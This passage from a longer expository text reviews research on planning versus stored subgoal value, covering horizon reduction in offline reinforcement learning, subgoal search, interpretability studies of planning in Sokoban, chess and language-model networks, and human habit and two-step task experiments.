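For example, when the laboratory door is unlocked, the robot can deliver the parcel directly in 13 steps or go through the mail room in 19. With a reward of 30 for the parcel, a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, the direct route has a value of 17 and the detour a value of 11. If the robot can also pick up mail worth 10 on the detour, the detour's value rises to 21 and the robot takes that route. When nobody wants the mail any more, the same calculation gives 11 again. As long as the robot updates $w$, the detour keeps no worth from when it was useful, so step 5 of the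 argument does not apply here.

The stored totals depend on the policy and on the building. If a new wall blocks the direct route, they are wrong, and changing $w$ cannot correct them. The agent can also choose only among behaviours it has already learned. If it has no stored route that passes the coffee room, none of its totals includes coffee, so raising the reward for coffee has no effect. It then has to plan or learn a new route, and planning by search requires the same exponential growth in computation. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* reports that Lucas Lehnert and Michael Littman have combined successor features with bisimulation, so that an agent can merge states and still recompute value for new tasks. This addresses changes in reward more than changes in the world, so a robot in an altered building still needs an accurate model of what its actions now do.

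## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

An agent with a table of values doesn't have to search, but it first has to obtain the values. Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube are exact because his program could work backward from the solved cube. A robot that doesn't know what its actions do can't work backward, so it has to learn values from experience. Step 4 of the argument assumes that storing worth avoids the problem of a long horizon, but long horizons also make worth hard to learn.

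### How errors build up

Most methods that learn value use temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the agent corrects each estimate using its estimate for the state that comes next. Suppose the delivery robot thinks it is $V(s)$ steps from finishing, takes one step and arrives in state $s'$. It then adjusts the old estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,1 + V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The robot can learn from a single step without finishing the delivery, and it can combine steps from different deliveries. But the only cost it knows for certain is the one at the goal, which is zero. That knowledge spreads back one state at a time, first to the state next to the goal, then to the one before it, and so on.

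A large task needs a neural network instead of a table, and a network fits each target only approximately. Each estimate then becomes part of the next target, so the errors compound. If every fit leaves the estimate 0.1 per cent too high, the estimate for a state twenty steps from the goal is about 1 per cent too high, and the estimate for a state 4,096 steps away is about 14 times its true value.

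Inflating every estimate equally would do little harm, since the robot only compares its options. But a network's errors differ from state to state, and a step toward the goal and a step away from it lead to states whose true distances from the goal differ by only two steps. For a robot 4,096 steps from the goal, an error of 0.1 per cent in one estimate is about four steps, enough to make the wrong direction look better.

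One remedy is to record $n$ steps in a row and set the target to $n$ plus the estimate for the final state (an $n$-step return). With $n = 64$, the chain from the goal has 64 links instead of 4,096, and the same 0.1 per cent error leaves the estimate only about 3 per cent too high. However, the target now includes all 64 recorded steps, so if the robot made a good first move and then wandered, the move looks worse than it was.

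Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether errors accumulate this way. They used a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared networks trained with one-step and 64-step targets. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

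The 64-step version learned from recordings of either 64 right actions in a row or 64 wrong ones. Wandering was therefore not a problem, though it could be in real recordings, which are less uniform.

### A billion recorded steps

The main experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Park and colleagues chose four simulated robot tasks that, to their knowledge, no offline method had solved. In one, an arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. Two are versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons, which the arm must press in the right combination. In the last, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The recordings came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around the maze at random, and the datasets ranged from one million to one billion steps.

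Park and colleagues also removed other sources of difficulty by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out goals that would require generalizing beyond the recordings. With two cubes or 16 buttons, standard methods generally improved as the data grew, so the scripts produced suitable recordings.

On the full tasks, none of the four standard methods came close to solving everything, even with a billion steps. All four scored zero on the eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC, which combines TD learning with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, scored 19 per cent with ten million steps and 16 per cent with a billion. It usually solved one of the five test goals and never the other four. CRL, which learns value without TD learning, did best of the four on the maze.

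Enlarging the SAC+BC network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks but not on the cubes, and took eight days of training. Park and colleagues tried nine kinds of change in all, including transformers, ensembles of ten value networks and different learning rates. Larger batches and five times as much training helped on the maze but not on the other three tasks.

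### What a shorter horizon changed

They then shortened two horizons separately. The value horizon is the number of successive updates needed to carry value back from the goal, and $n$-step returns shorten it. The policy horizon is the distance to the policy's target. A hierarchical policy shortens it by first choosing a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and then choosing actions to reach it. The table gives success rates in per cent after training on a billion steps, or 100 million for the maze.

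| Method | Horizon shortened | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no stored value | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with subgoals, no stored value | policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | none | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with $n$-step returns | value | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| HIQL | policy | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
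| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

Shortening the value horizon helped greatly on the puzzles and the maze, with the network and the rest of the training unchanged. It did not help on the cubes, where only methods with subgoals scored above zero. Park and colleagues attribute the cube result to the complexity of the policy. Even with perfect values, a network without subgoals has to learn which arm movement suits every distant arrangement of eight cubes. Choosing a movement toward a subgoal 50 steps away is much simpler.

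SHARSA, the paper's own method, is an unusually direct test of storing the worth of subgoals. One network, trained by imitation, proposes 32 subgoals. A value network rates them, and another imitation network tries to reach the best one. Without the value network, SHARSA would be the method in the second row, imitation with subgoals. Adding the ratings raised the score from 5 to 96 per cent on the 20-button puzzle, from 4 to 71 on the 24-button one and from 27 to 53 on the maze. This is good evidence for step 4 on those tasks. The recordings show buttons being pressed at random, so imitating them gives little information about which subgoal leads to the solution.

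The ratings did not consistently improve scores on the cubes. With 100 million steps, SHARSA scored 36 per cent against 26 for imitation with subgoals, but with a billion steps it scored 21 against 27.

The value network's input includes the current state, the final goal and the subgoal. Its rating of the key could therefore fall once the door is open, unlike the single number that the delivery robot stored.

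No method solved all four tasks. Park and colleagues also note that using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it. Segments of 50 steps make the chain 50 times shorter, but its length still grows in proportion to the length of the task.

### When short segments hide the answer

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, however much data the agent has. They give three small constructed examples with proof sketches, but no experiments.

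One of them is easy to restate with the delivery robot. In the mail room, the robot either takes the key or leaves it, and then walks down a long corridor to the locked laboratory. Suppose training uses segments of the recordings that begin after the mail room, end before the door, and show the robot's position but not what it is carrying. The segments look the same whether or not the robot took the key, so no method that uses only them can determine whether taking it was a good idea, no matter how many segments there are.

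Another example has the same gap in the recordings. Two routes lead to different rewards, but the agent's representation merges all their states except the last, which no segment includes. The short segments keep the agent from discovering that this state abstraction is faulty.

In the remaining example, a greedy action earns one point at each step but triggers a penalty at the end. With segments of 50 steps and a penalty of 1,000, always being greedy looks 51 points better than being patient if the agent counts only rewards within the segment, but it is 949 points worse over the whole task.

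Nidadala and Guthi connect this example to $n$-step returns, but the example applies fully only to an agent that ignores everything after the segment. An $n$-step return adds the stored value of the segment's last state. If that state shows whether the agent has been greedy, the penalty can reach earlier segments through the stored value. The examples with missing first actions don't fit Park and colleagues' experiments, because those agents learned from exact positions and from segments taken throughout the recordings. Nidadala and Guthi describe their results as complementary to those experiments.

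Short segments are safe under a proposed condition called $H$-sufficiency, which holds if any policy that produces the same segments of length $H$ as the best policy also earns the same total reward. Success rates alone aren't enough to check this condition, and it can easily fail when an early choice matters much later. Subgoals rely on a similar assumption, that good solutions to the pieces add up to a good solution of the whole. This assumption also limited the hierarchical planners.

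### Joining segments

An agent can also combine estimates for short trips into estimates for longer ones. The shortest trip from A to C is no longer than the shortest trip from A to B plus the shortest trip from B to C. An agent that knows the lengths of one-step trips can therefore estimate two-step trips, then four-step trips, and reach 4,096 steps after twelve doublings. If each fit again makes the estimate 0.1 per cent too high, the final estimate is only about 1.2 per cent too high, compared with 14 times too high for one-step learning.

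Park and colleagues list shortest-path methods of this kind among the open directions. *Transitive RL*, which Seohong Park and other co-authors published later in 2025, is one such method and reports better results than earlier methods on long goal-reaching tasks. The difficulty is choosing B, the halfway point. If the agent considers every possible halfway point and takes the one with the shortest estimated path, it tends to pick the one whose path length the network underestimates most. *Transitive RL* therefore considers only halfway points that lie between A and C on a recorded path.

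The network in this method stores the cost of going from any state to any other, much as a route planner does for the junctions on a map. It gives no state a fixed worth. The method needs halfway points to learn, but how useful each one is depends on where the trip starts and ends.

### Subgoals, stored value and search together

Subgoals can also make errors in stored value less harmful during a search. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, tested this on Rubik's Cube, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on proofs of mathematical inequalities. Their method has four parts:

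1. A generator network proposes states that should lie a few steps closer to the solution.
2. A low-level policy, or a small exhaustive search in Sokoban, looks for a way to reach each proposed state, and the program discards those it can't reach.
3. A value network estimates how far each remaining state is from the solution.
4. A planner continues from the most promising state and repeats the process.

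The networks learned from example solutions. For comparison, Czechowski and colleagues ran best-first search, which also continues from the state that a value network rates most promising but moves one action at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent. The largest budget was 400 nodes for proofs and 5,000 for Sokoban.

| Task | Search | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
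| Proofs of 15 steps | Single actions | 9 | 24 | 47 |
| | Subgoals | 38 | 91 | 91 |
| Sokoban, 12 × 12 board | Single actions | 15 | 46 | 83 |
| | Subgoals | 66 | 79 | 93 |
| Sokoban, 20 × 20 board | Single actions | 2 | 10 | 58 |
| | Subgoals | 46 | 55 | 77 |

On the larger Sokoban board, the program with subgoals solved about as many puzzles in a search of 50 nodes as the program without them solved in a search of 1,000. These counts leave out the small searches between subgoals, which took less than 1 per cent of the running time. On Rubik's Cube, the program with subgoals solved nearly every cube, while the program without them solved fewer than one in ten.

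Subgoals reduce the number of levels in the search. Czechowski and colleagues suspect that they also help because the value network's errors matter less over longer distances. In Sokoban, one step toward the solution raised the estimated value by 1.34 on average, while estimates for similar states equally far from the solution had a standard deviation of 2.43, so a single correct step can easily look like a mistake. In the proofs that their program found, the estimated value fell on 32 per cent of single steps but only 2 per cent of four-step moves.

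One experiment isolated the effect by adding random noise to the true distance in a six-dimensional grid. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20 steps, single-step search reached the goal within 500 nodes in 0.6 per cent of runs, while search with subgoals up to four steps away did so in 98.3 per cent.

On small Sokoban boards, about 65 per cent of the generator's proposals were closer to the solution, 17 per cent were farther away and another 5 per cent made the puzzle unsolvable. More distant subgoals make the search shallower but are harder to generate and to reach. On proofs and Rubik's Cube, subgoals three or four steps ahead worked best.

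*Fast and Precise* (Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues, 2022) varies the distance to the next subgoal. Its method, Adaptive Subgoal Search, uses several generators, which in Sokoban propose subgoals eight, four and two steps ahead. It tries the longest distance first and falls back to shorter ones when it gets stuck. Another network quickly rejects subgoals that look unreachable. With a budget of 50 nodes, the method found about 60 per cent of the 15-step proofs, while the fixed-distance method found almost none and best-first search at most 10 per cent. Czechowski and colleagues had measured 38 per cent for their method at the same budget, so figures are safer to compare within each paper than between them.

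All of these programs used a value network, so the comparisons show what subgoals add to stored value, but not whether stored value is necessary. For problems whose states consist of separate facts, Czechowski and colleagues expect width-based search to outperform the planners they used. Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner uses this kind of search and doesn't estimate distances.

SAVE, by contrast, combines stored values with search but does not use subgoals. It starts each tree search from learned values for the available actions, then trains those values on the search's improved estimates as well as on real experience. Besides the Tightrope game, Hamrick and colleagues tested it on physical construction tasks and Atari games. It earned more reward with less training than methods that learned without search, and it performed well with very small searches.

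### What planning and hierarchy contribute

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) tested how search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight kinds of task, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and a small version of Go. The researchers switched search on or off separately for computing training targets, choosing actions during training and choosing actions in the final test. Search helped most during training, where it supplied better targets and more useful experience. Shallow searches did as well as more complex ones except on the tasks that needed the most reasoning, and search alone was not enough for the agent to generalize well to new situations.

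These results favour amortization, since most of the benefit of planning ended up in the trained network. They provide little evidence about subgoals, because MuZero plans in single actions.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum et al., 2019) attributes most of the benefit of subgoals on simulated walking, navigation and object-moving tasks to better exploration. An agent that commits to a subgoal covers more ground than one that chooses again at every step. For example, a robot in a long corridor that picks a random direction before every step is typically about 10 steps from its start after 100 steps, but about 32 steps away if it keeps each direction for ten steps. Agents without a hierarchy that explored in this way did about as well as hierarchical agents, so those tasks did not require subgoals.

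The agents in Park and colleagues' experiments never gathered any data, so exploration can't explain the results. This makes the experiments better evidence that subgoals help with a long horizon itself. Together with the search experiments, they support dividing up a long task more clearly than they support storing what each part is worth. Long chains of TD updates made stored values less reliable, and on the puzzles those values were of little use until the chains were shortened. On the maze, HIQL did well with a long chain by combining it with subgoals. On the cubes, with the longest recordings, imitation with subgoals, which stores no values, did at least as well as any method that also rated the subgoals.

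## Planning inside trained networks

Park and colleagues could measure the effect of rating subgoals because they had built a separate network to do it. Most trained networks have no separate part for this. They may contain stored answers, a learned procedure for working answers out, or some of each. Their scores alone don't show which, so researchers have begun to examine what the networks compute as they make a decision.

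### Reading a network and changing it

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, and they hold whatever it has stored from training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the current input, so a plan for today's delivery would have to appear in the activations.

Probing tests whether a network's activations carry information about a subgoal the agent will later reach. Suppose a trained network steers the delivery robot. A researcher runs it on thousands of deliveries, records the activations while the robot is still in the corridor, and notes whether the robot later went to the mail room. The researcher then fits a small classifier, the probe, to predict the visit from the activations. If it predicts well on new deliveries, the activations carry information about the visit. But the probe might have worked out the prediction itself, for example by learning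 that a locked door usually leads to a trip for the key. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, or to a network with random weights, and compare the results.

Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, the researcher changes the activations, lets the rest of the network run as usual and watches the behaviour. One can set some activations to zero (ablation), copy them from a run on a different input (activation patching), or push them in the direction that a probe has found. A linear probe scores a possible outcome $k$ by multiplying the activations $g$ by a list of weights $w_k$, so the simplest push is

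$$g' = g + w_k.$$

A probe for "will visit the mail room" with weights (3, −1) gives activations (1, 2) a score of 1. Adding the weights to the activations gives (4, 1), which raises the score to 11. If the robot then sets off for the mail room when it otherwise would not have, those activations help cause the trip.

### Routes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on 900,000 levels by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. DRC runs three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solved 99 per cent of the levels in a separate test set.

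They then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. A network that only looked up stored moves should gain nothing from the extra time. DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later looked for the plan itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps in the same way. Each probe used only the 32 activations that a layer keeps for that square, but did far better than probes on the raw input. On the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a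 time, and the network sometimes abandoned one and sent the box another way. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

To test whether the routes guide behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent. The controls used randomly initialized probes, and their results varied widely.

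| Layer | Agent takes the long route | Control | Agent pushes a box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These levels were small and hand-made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested hard standard levels, making the smallest change to the network's activations that raised a probe's score to a chosen value. The probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed what the agent did in 49 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent if success with any of the three other directions was enough.

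Taufeeque and colleagues also probed the network for something closer to a subgoal, the target the agent would fill next. The probe was partly successful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 54 out of 100, but changing the representation it detected altered the agent's behaviour in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The network may represent routes and have no separate list of subgoals that drives its choices. They also found no estimate of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

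A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), revised part of this picture by examining the network's weights as well as its activations. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, a high activation means that a box or the agent will move from that square in the direction that channel represents. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

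The weights between these channels encode where each move leads, and they extend a route by copying its activation to the next square. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network therefore represents rival plans for a time. Taufeeque and colleagues count it as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted.

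This search avoids much of the exponential growth in $b^d$. Each round of computation extends every route by a few squares at once, so a route twice as long takes roughly twice as many rounds. This works because the network keeps one set of activations for each square, however many routes lead there. The method is unlikely to solve every level, because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and a larger version of DRC left a fifth of the hardest set unsolved. Long routes are also a problem. On long zigzag corridors, a version adapted to larger boards solved every grid up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upward, however long it ran. A 1.4-fold increase in the weights that extend routes enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level.

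Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channels' activations to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network uses them to choose. The activations do not count steps, although every step reduced the reward in training. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect first. It computes this value from the current layout, so the value is not stored subgoal worth in the sense of step 4. In training, the network stored the effects of moves and the rule that routes start at boxes and targets.

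One of the network's habits looks more like stored worth. Placing a box on a target earns one point immediately, and finishing the level earns ten, but some levels become unsolvable if the agent fills the first target too early. The network solved some levels only when it had six idle steps to compute before moving. On those levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon without the idle steps, and the extra computation stopped this. The trained agent also often walks in a circle before it pushes anything, which lowers its reward, and six idle steps at the start cut this early circling by about 75 per cent.

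### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays well without search, and it is easy to inspect because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied activations from it into the network's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

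In the middle layers, the square where the player's *second* move would land mattered far more than almost any other. In the rook example that square is h4, where nothing has happened yet. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the remaining squares, the effect was typically equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

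The player's second move is the third half-move, counting the opponent's reply. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh half-move, where the signal was weak but still above that of a random network. In some positions with two good lines of play, disturbing a later move in one line made the network more likely to choose the other. With 30 options at each turn, a full search to the seventh half-move would cover about 22 billion sequences. Cruz's experiments show the network following one or two of them, and he could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as the explanation.

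What the network has learned about good moves in general can override this look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the network's preferred move after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network preferred the winning move at some layer but finally chose a different one. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. The look-ahead still worked, since probes could decode the later winning move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

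Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with terms from the old hand-written Stockfish evaluation, such as king safety, and found that the last layers favoured safer moves. Steering one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

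This is a stored preference for something usually useful that overrides a correct plan, much as we would expect from step 5 of the argument. But the network has learned to favour certain moves, not to value safety over winning. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, its value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose, so its move preferences and value estimates disagree, as Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic did. The fault also seems to come from positions that were rare or absent in training, because the search that supplies the training targets puts 93 per cent of its visits on the winning move.

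### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word, or piece of a word, at a time, but at least one appears to plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". The model's line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had apparently chosen the last word before it wrote the rest of the line.

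Follow-up studies of open-weight models disagree. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line could change the final rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words in between seemed to do little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the steered model was as likely to reach it after words written for the old rhyme as after words written for the new one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the rhyme experiments on smaller open models, using 8,640 lines, and found that these models had no plan for the rhyme at the line break and chose it when they wrote it. The paper suggests that planning ahead begins somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

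Part of the disagreement may come from different standards of evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between two tests. The first is whether a probe can decode the coming rhyme from the activations at a given place in the network. The second is whether replacing those activations with ones from another rhyme steers the line toward that rhyme. A model can pass the first test but fail the second.

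Writing a line of verse takes only a short plan, and the same tools are hard to apply to longer ones. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that the method needs distinct internal features for the thing planned. Small models have such features for rhyme sounds, probably because verse is common in their training text, but the search found none for types of code or for cooking. The models may still plan in those areas by other means, according to the paper.

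### Testing for stored worth

A rhyme that a model has chosen in advance is a subgoal, and so is a box on a target. Finding a subgoal in a network's activations does not show that the network has stored the subgoal's worth. A route planner, for example, also represents the next motorway junction, but it chooses that junction by adding up distances rather than looking up a stored value.

The interventions don't settle whether trained networks store the worth of subgoals either. In Sokoban, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the network toward a poor plan, it usually returned to a better one. But they changed only the network's activations, and any worth that training had stored would be in its weights, which stayed the same.

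A better test changes what the subgoal leads to, as psychologists do with people and animals in devaluation experiments. For the delivery robot, it could run as follows:

1. Train the network on deliveries to a locked laboratory and on other errands through open doors, so that it has met open doors but never made a delivery through one.
2. Find the activations that stand for fetching the key, and confirm by intervention that they send the robot to the mail room.
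3. Leave the laboratory door open where the robot can see it, and use a probe to check that the network has registered this.
4. See whether the activations for fetching the key stay high and whether the robot still goes for it.

If the activations fade and the robot walks straight to the laboratory, the network was deriving the need for the key from the state of the door. If the robot still fetches the key, it may have stored the key's worth or just a habit of going to the mail room. Moving the key to another room in plain view would distinguish these two explanations, because a robot that had stored the key's worth would go to the new room, while one acting from habit would go to the mail room.

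## Experiments on human planning

People are the most familiar example of agents that plan long tasks, such as careers and building projects, with brains far too slow for exhaustive search. Psychologists have worked for decades to separate what people work out on the spot from what they remember. The devaluation test proposed above for trained networks comes from this work.

### Does the habit outlast the reward?

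Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an early version of the test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food, so that they no longer wanted it. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing. A rat that connects the lever with the food, and the food with feeling ill, should press less, and these rats did. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing.

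Such a rat is using something it has stored, which may be how good pressing is or only a link between the sight of the lever and the movement. The test doesn't show which. For the delivery robot, that is the difference between storing a worth and storing a choice. Some models of habit contain no values. In these models, an action becomes more likely only because the animal has often performed it, and this also reproduces the effect of long training.

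The effect of training is harder to produce in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they wanted no more. Volunteers who had trained for three days kept working for the unwanted snack, while those with one day of training did not. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and co-authors reported five failed attempts to induce habits by extra training. Hardwick and co-authors (2019) had more success by limiting response time. After participants had practised for several days, the researchers changed the correct response to some of the symbols on a screen. People forced to answer within a fraction of a second often gave the old response, but gave the right one if they had slightly longer. A habit can therefore exist without showing in behaviour, because people usually have time to override it by planning.

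### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and co-authors published a test of planning that does not require changing the reward's value. A participant chooses between two pictures. The left one leads to room A 70 per cent of the time and to room B otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. In each room the participant makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of earning one drift slowly over the session.

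Unusual trials help distinguish planning from repeating the last winning choice. Suppose a participant picks the left picture, lands in room B by chance and wins. Someone who repeats the last winning choice will pick the left picture again, while someone who plans will switch to the right one, because it leads to room B more often. Daw and co-authors found both tendencies in the same people. Researchers call the first model-free, since it needs no model of where the pictures lead, and the second model-based.

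Researchers still dispute how much of this behavior is habit. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued that people who misunderstand the task can appear to act from habit, and with better instructions their participants planned almost all the time. A replication with 59 people still found a mixture of planning and habit. Even with the improved instructions, small changes, such as always pairing the same picture with the same key, made people rely more on habit. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) compared the task with an older devaluation test and found a weak link between the two measures of planning and none between the two measures of habit.

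In the original version, Wouter Kool and colleagues found no reliable relation between how much 197 people planned and how much they earned (a correlation of 0.10). In a redesigned task, where participants could learn more from each outcome about which room was better, the correlation among 184 people was 0.55, and people planned more without being told to. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by five on some trials, people planned more on those trials in the redesigned task but not in the original. People seem to put more effort into planning when it increases their earnings.

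How much people plan also depends on whether the situation repeats. In an experiment with 140 people, those whose starting situation often changed later planned more than those who kept meeting the same one. This fits the earlier calculation for the robot's table of subgoal distances, where storing an answer saves computation only if the same question comes up again.

### Habit in the choice of goals

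These experiments concern habits of action, whereas step 4 of the argument is about the worth of subgoals. The closest human test is in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015). Cushman and Morris start by observing that planning is a good way to reach a goal but a poor way to find one, since a person could consider an enormous number of goals at any moment. In their example, obtaining interviews was a good goal for a journalist yesterday and will be one tomorrow, so a remembered worth is enough to select it. But the journalist has to plan afresh how to get each interview, because reaching a president and reaching a dissident take quite different steps.

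Their experiments modify the two-step task so that a participant's choice of action reveals a goal. There are four actions, and the participant sees two of them at a time. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue room, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Each action also has the same small chance of leading to a green room. On the critical trials, a participant picks action 1, evidently aiming for the blue room, but lands in the green room by chance and wins something there.

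A planner should learn nothing about the blue room from this reward. If the reward only strengthened a habit of taking action 1, people would choose action 1 more often and action 3 no more than before. But they also became more likely to choose action 3, which they had not just taken and which has only its usual destination in common with action 1. The reward had reinforced the goal of reaching the blue room. Similarly, the delivery robot might set out for the key, take a wrong turn, find a coin, and then value the key more, whichever route led to it. Cushman and Morris found this effect in several experiments.

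This fits the argument's definition of a stored subgoal worth almost exactly, and people use it along with planning. However, the participants did not need it, because there were only a few rooms and working out the value of each would have taken little effort. The objection about misunderstood instructions also applies here, since someone who suspected that the green room's reward depended on where they had been heading would behave the same way.

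The experiment also doesn't show how long a goal keeps its worth once it is no longer rewarded. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 86 people. On each trial, participants saw a cloud of coloured moving shapes, and a symbol indicated whether to judge its colour, shape or direction. Correct answers were rewarded 85 per cent of the time under one of these rules and 15 per cent of the time under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants completed 192 trials that they knew carried no reward.

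The formerly rewarded rule kept its advantage. The odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high as under the other rules, enough to raise accuracy from 74 to about 77 per cent, and responses were 1.73 per cent faster. A habit should also make it harder to do something else, but Ballard and colleagues found little sign of this. Switching away from the rewarded rule took no longer than switching between the other two. People were 1.45 per cent slower when using a rule that had to compete with the rewarded one, but only while rewards were available.

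Because a symbol specified the rule on every trial, participants never had to decide which goal to pursue. The experiment shows that rewarding a goal can make it easier to carry out even after the reward ends. It doesn't test whether people would still choose that goal.

### Planning a few steps, then relying on memory

Chess programs search to a limited depth and then apply a stored evaluation. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people do the same. The experiment added a third stage to the two-step task. Each of the first two choices had a usual result (70 per cent) and a rare one (30 per cent), and together they led to one of four final states. Only one final state gave a point at any time, and it did so for about five trials before the point moved to another.

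The task separates three strategies by what a person does at the first choice after winning a point:

| First move went | Second move went | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses stored value | Uses habit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as usual | as usual | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| as usual | the rare way | switches | repeats | repeats |
| the rare way | as usual | switches | switches | repeats |
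| the rare way | the rare way | repeats | switches | repeats |

Someone who plans both steps heads for the final state where the point was, while someone who plans only one step heads for the middle state they passed through, because its stored value has risen, and ignores how they got from there to the point. One-step planning needs this stored value because the middle states never hold a point, so a person who looked one step ahead and remembered nothing would see no difference between the options.

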